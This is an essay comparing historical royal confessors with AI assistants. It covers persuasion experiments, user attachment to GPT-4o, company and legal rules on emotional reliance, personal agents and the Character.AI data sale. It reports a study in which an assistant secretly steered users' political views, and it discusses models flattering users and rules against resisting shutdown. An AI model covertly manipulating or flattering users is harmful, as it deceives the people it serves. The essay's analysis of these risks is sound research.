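The best experiments on whether a chatbot can change what people think are about politics. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In studies like this, researchers pay people to discuss a political issue with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, but most people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot outside an experiment.

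In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) designed an experiment closer to ordinary use. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone version, and recruited registered voters from three American states. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

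One group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was told to do this in passing, and only when the conversation gave it a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or personal finances. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these two groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their opinion on basic income.

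The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The covert effect is statistically uncertain and could be anywhere from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the right one. On a more sensitive measure combining three questions, covert persuasion did have a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

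The covert assistant rarely had an opportunity to argue its position on basic income. It mentioned the topic in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw a mention. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see at least one. When only a third had after five weeks, they added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant's home page for all three groups. Even with these additions, people had an average of three conversations that mentioned basic income if their assistant argued for it, and fewer than two if it argued against it.

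Rarity does not explain the whole result. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who met at least one argument from the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only people who met such an argument, the average effect on them was the overall effect divided by that share:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The messages were probably weak. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings saw more than twice as many arguments as the others, but did not change their minds any more.

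The researchers also checked that covert instructions could influence people who did discuss the subject at some length. In the third week, before the main experiment, they paid people to talk to the assistant about social media. Some used a version instructed to present social media favourably, and others used a balanced version. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 of a standard deviation, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

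Users of the covert assistant were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary one to think their assistant was biased or to suspect it of trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But the two groups trusted their assistants about equally. A company that tried to persuade more forcefully would presumably lose more users, or at least attract more suspicion.

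This is the best available evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change millions of political opinions by altering a chatbot's instructions. It deserves more weight than the earlier experiments on that question because it included the step of getting people to the subject, which they left out. The comparison of 1 and 21 points slightly overstates the advantage of the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people who had an opening for a conversation about basic income in the 24 hours before the measurement, the covert effect was about three times the average, though the researchers found this in a later analysis and do not treat it as causal.

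The result applies less well to advice about personal decisions. Few people mention basic income to a chatbot, but someone who asks whether to leave a husband or refuse an operation has already raised the subject and wants an answer. The assistant can then discuss it for an hour. But people know far more about their own marriages than about basic income and have more to lose, so they may be harder to persuade. The experiment cannot show which of these differences matters more.

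The study also did not test attachment. People had spent only a month using the assistant for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims before the persuasion began. Their average trust in it was only moderate, at 3.4 on a five-point scale. The covert effect was larger among people who trusted the assistant beforehand (0.060 standard deviations) than among those who did not (0.021), but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Even a reliable difference would not show that trust caused the larger effect, because the researchers did not randomly decide who trusted the assistant.

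A confessor could refuse absolution until the king changed his policy. The assistant in Velez and colleagues' experiment never made its help conditional on anything, so they measured persuasion without leverage. Kirk and colleagues made people more attached to the model but did not use it to push them towards a particular decision. A proper test of leverage would need to record what people planned to do, make them attached to the model, and then use it to push them towards a particular decision. An ethics board would be unlikely to allow this for an important decision.

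## Rules for AI assistants that people are attached to

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers only. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that some people had grown attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for trying to please.

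OpenAI had some warning. When it tested GPT-4o's voice in 2024, it noticed people forming emotional bonds with the model, and one person told the model, "This is our last day together." AllSides (2024) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged a risk of "emotional reliance". The company thought that remembering details about users would make the model a compelling product but might also make people depend on it too much.

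The protest clearly passes the influence test, because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and restored it only after users asked for it back. It is harder to say how much of the pressure came from attachment. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to other models, and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Someone who needed more time, such as a novelist halfway through a draft, could have protested without being fond of the model.

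The Jesuits had likewise given in to Archduke Charles over Father Blyssem because they could not risk offending him. ChatGPT subscribers mattered that much only collectively, when thousands of them complained in the same week.

OpenAI then made GPT-4o easier to give up by using the complaints to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and by letting people adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. It announced the second withdrawal on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February, as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. This probably understates the attachment, because only paying users could choose it. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026)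 reported that some were building their own versions before the deadline.

### What the rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2025, two months after the protests, OpenAI added a section on users' ties to other people. The assistant may be warm, but it may not form a relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". It may not flirt or become more intimate on its own initiative. Neither users nor the developers who build products on OpenAI's models can switch this rule off.

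OpenAI illustrates the rule with sample conversations. If a user admits to romantic feelings for the assistant, it can answer that such feelings are all right as long as they don't make the user withdraw from real life, but it must not say that the user means the world to it. If a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, it should help the user think about what has changed rather than say yes.

Another rule forbids the assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. In the sample conversation, a user who is short of money asks about a paid plan, and the assistant replies that the free one may be enough. In March 2026 OpenAI described the rule as a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

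The rules for teenagers are stricter. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced in August that ChatGPT should avoid romantic language with under-18s, should not encourage them to depend on it emotionally, and should not suggest that it is conscious or feels anything. It should also not call itself a friend, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. OpenAI's Allison Mishkin told Fortune (2026) that staff had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with a model. The company applies these rules to anyone who says they are 13 to 17 or whom its software judges to be under 18.

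Anthropic relies more on its model's judgement. It published its current constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026, and Fortune (2026) explains that the model uses the document during training to criticise and revise its own answers. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, allows forms of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so relying on Claude for it is fine. Under the document, Claude should also support someone who relies on it emotionally, while showing that it cares whether the person has other support. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is.

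Anthropic says it avoids a fixed rule here because of what Claude might learn from one. If Claude were trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, it might learn that it cared more about protecting itself than about the person. But Anthropic accepts that clear rules make violations easier to identify. Nobody can easily check whether a user would endorse a habit on reflection, particularly if the user is lonely and enjoys the habit.

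Microsoft AI published its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026, and it is still a draft. It is 37 pages long, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The code is mainly about human control. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that it bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Microsoft intends it to guide the models it develops from 2027.

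California has gone further and passed a law, Senate Bill 243, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and must publish a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The original bill would have banned operators from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them talking, but legislators removed this ban. The law therefore does little about adults who know that a companion is artificial and are attached to it anyway.

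China's internet regulator dealt with attachment more directly in draft measures on human-like AI, published for comment in December 2025. The draft would bar providers from designing services to replace human contact or create dependence. Providers would also have to watch for signs of dependence and step in when they found them, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let users leave easily.

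| Rules | Who checks | If a system breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI | OpenAI can retrain or withdraw the model |
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic, which promises to publish known failures | Anthropic can retrain or withdraw the model |
| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft, once the code is in use | Microsoft can retrain or withdraw the model |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | Courts, when an injured person sues; operators also report to a state office from July 2027 | Damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater, and court orders |
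| China's draft measures of December 2025 | The internet regulator | Orders to correct the fault or suspend the service |

The companies do check their models. In late 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI says an updated GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations. That is a large improvement, but the percentages do not show how many bad answers remain, and they come from OpenAI's own evaluations and from clinicians' reviews. In March 2026 *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), also from OpenAI, presented a broader set of tests of how well models follow the Model Spec.

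When ChatGPT for Teens appeared, Meetali Jain, who runs the campaign group Tech Justice Law, objected that nobody can hold OpenAI to its word if it polices itself (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*). The objection is fair even if OpenAI tests honestly, because outsiders can't tell whether it does or whether it chooses tests that make it look good.

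### Comparison with the Jesuit instruction of 1602

Acquaviva, the Jesuit superior general, told confessors to redirect a prince's devotion from themselves to the order. OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to encourage users to turn to other people. In principle, the companies' approach is much better for the person receiving advice, because it leads them to call a friend instead of becoming attached to the adviser's organisation.

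OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o was closer to Acquaviva's plan. It gave its newer models some of the warmth that people had liked in GPT-4o, to help those users switch. This helped OpenAI, which cited the improvements as one reason it could now retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it spared users a sudden loss. But a subscriber who becomes as fond of GPT-5.2 as they were of GPT-4o is no less dependent than before.

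Moving a person's affection from an adviser to an institution can still protect that person, if the institution then uses its freedom to remove a bad adviser. The countess of Lemos would probably have been better off with a confessor whom Acquaviva could discipline. But the institution decides what counts as bad. Vitelleschi, Acquaviva's successor, supported Caussin's removal because Caussin had angered Richelieu, not because he had advised Louis XIII badly. A company might likewise withdraw a model that had served its users well because it was expensive to run or had embarrassed the company. Redirecting affection therefore mainly protects the institution, and protects the user only when their interests coincide or when an outsider can make the institution act in the user's interest.

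The rules on gain have a similar weakness. Acquaviva barred confessors from accepting presents, but the order still benefited when a grateful prince founded a college. An AI assistant cannot own anything, so all the gain goes to the company. OpenAI forbids the model to push a paid plan in conversation, but users who are attached to ChatGPT have a reason to keep paying anyway. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, which is central to its mission. The Jesuits could have defended royal patronage in the same way, since it paid for schools. The argument may be sincere in both cases, but an institution can use it as a respectable reason to keep a profitable person attached. People in experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the model that agreed with them, so the most profitable behaviour may not be the most honest.

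Acquaviva tried to keep confessors out of politics while letting them speak about injustice, but could not find the boundary between the two. OpenAI has the same trouble with professional advice. By default, its models should give people information on legal, medical and financial matters, but not the definitive advice that a licensed professional would give. In OpenAI's example, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares. The approved answer first declines to give direct financial advice, but then gives sensible financial advice by saying that most people do better with broad index funds than with individual stocks.

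OpenAI wants the assistant to be neutral on contested moral questions too, but developers can change this. In one of its examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. By default the assistant must also keep a developer's instructions confidential. Acquaviva was more open, since the prince got a copy of the rules and knew whose orders his confessor was under. The Model Spec is public, but people using another company's product built on OpenAI's model cannot read the instructions that company has added.

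Supervision was weak in both periods, mainly because the advice itself was hard to check. Acquaviva could check where a confessor slept but not what he told the king. California can check whether an operator shows its reminders every three hours. It is much harder to check whether the chatbot gave a miserable user good advice between reminders, and a court will usually consider that only after something has gone wrong.

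### Differences between a confessor and an assistant

Vitelleschi, the Jesuit superior general, had little control over Lamormaini, Emperor Ferdinand II's confessor. OpenAI can change every copy of a model in an afternoon, and it can test the new version on thousands of difficult conversations before anyone uses it, which no superior general could do with a priest. OpenAI's greater control over its models is the strongest reason to expect better of AI assistants than of royal confessors.

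Companies do not have complete control over their assistants. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post by reservoirsamples from inside OpenAI, explains that a model's behaviour comes partly from deliberate choices and partly from how training generalises, with some unintended results. In the warmth experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, changing a model's tone also made it less accurate. The protests of August 2025 suggest that a company may also know how to change its system but find that its customers won't accept the change.

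Inspection also reduces privacy. The Church allowed no exceptions to the secrecy of confession, so a priest could not reveal one even to prevent a murder. OpenAI automatically scans conversations for breaches of its policies and may alert the police if human reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The Chinese draft required providers to assess how dependent their users were, which they could hardly do without analysing intimate conversations. A regulator has to choose how much confidentiality to give up for supervision.

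An assistant also advises millions of people at once. Suppose ten million people ask the same assistant whether to leave their jobs, and a slight bias in its training persuades 1% of them to resign when they would otherwise have stayed. That would cause 100,000 extra resignations, although no single user would notice anything odd. If each person had asked a different friend, the friends' biases would have partly cancelled out. Catholic Europe had some variety of advice, since even Ferdinand II's Jesuit confessors disagreed about tolerating Protestants.

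The influence test is much easier to apply to an assistant with many users than to a royal adviser. Historians can't observe how Nicholas II would have ruled without Rasputin, but a company can ask users what they intend to do, give half of them a slightly different assistant, and compare their decisions. Velez and colleagues did something similar for political opinions. The company would need its users' informed consent, and an independent researcher would need the company's cooperation.

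A confessor at court had rivals, as Lamormaini did in Eggenberg and the theologians of 1635. Someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel at two in the morning gets advice from a single source, based only on that person's account. A second opinion is much easier to get now, since the user can put the same question to a rival company's model in a minute. But if the user describes the quarrel in the same one-sided way, that model may give the same flattering answer. The user also has to want a second opinion. Alexandra could have had dozens, but she treated them as disloyalty.

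The last difference is ambition. Ribera suspected confessors of wanting bishoprics, and Mendoça did become a bishop. An assistant has no career or family to provide for, and OpenAI's rules forbid it to seek money, data, computing power or its own survival for their own sake. Microsoft bars its models from resisting shutdown, so the companies evidently don't take this lack of ambition for granted. But a model can flatter a user without any ambition, simply because people rated flattering answers more highly during training.

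### Personal agents

AI assistants resemble court advisers more closely when they can act for their users. OpenAI introduced its personal agents, Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Meta has a rival agent, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

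Acquaviva forbade confessors to carry a prince's messages, so that petitioners would have no reason to court them. Carrying messages is one of the main uses of a personal AI agent, and businesses already have a reason to try to influence it. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes a service launched in November 2026 that lets firms send ChatGPT information about their products and see how often it mentions them.

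OpenAI's Model Spec requires the assistant and the user to agree on what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. The assistant may not go beyond this, even if that seems to be in the user's interest. The agreement must also set a time after which the assistant stops. In November, OpenAI launched a payment service, at first for some American subscribers on its Pro plan. The user sees the seller, the items, the total and the card, and then approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan.

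These rules protect well against theft and misunderstanding, and they are stricter than anything that restrained Rasputin's notes to ministers, but they protect less well against influence. When a user approves buying a particular coat, for example, the agent has already chosen which coats to show. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm too many trivial steps may start confirming everything automatically. Someone fond of the agent may do so sooner, though nobody seems to have tested this.

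### Character.AI and the sale of confidences

Character.AI ran a companion service on which people talked to invented characters. It was once worth more than $1 billion, and had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used the service. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Lawsuits are a weaker way to enforce rules when a company is bankrupt, because a family that wins damages has to compete with the other creditors for payment.

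Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI users' conversations, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

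This protects the youngest users, but adults also told the characters things they would not have told a stranger. They knew who owned the service, or could at least look it up, and the sale would pass what they said to another owner. The Jesuits could not have sold what Ferdinand confessed to Lamormaini, because the seal of confession bound the priest personally and he kept no transcript.

The sale also separates the adviser from the institution in a way Acquaviva never had to consider. He worried that a prince would follow his confessor and ignore the order. After a sale, a user may go on talking to the same character, with the same name and manner and perhaps a record of everything they have discussed, while a different company decides its purpose. A user who stays for the character's sake may not notice that the owner has changed.
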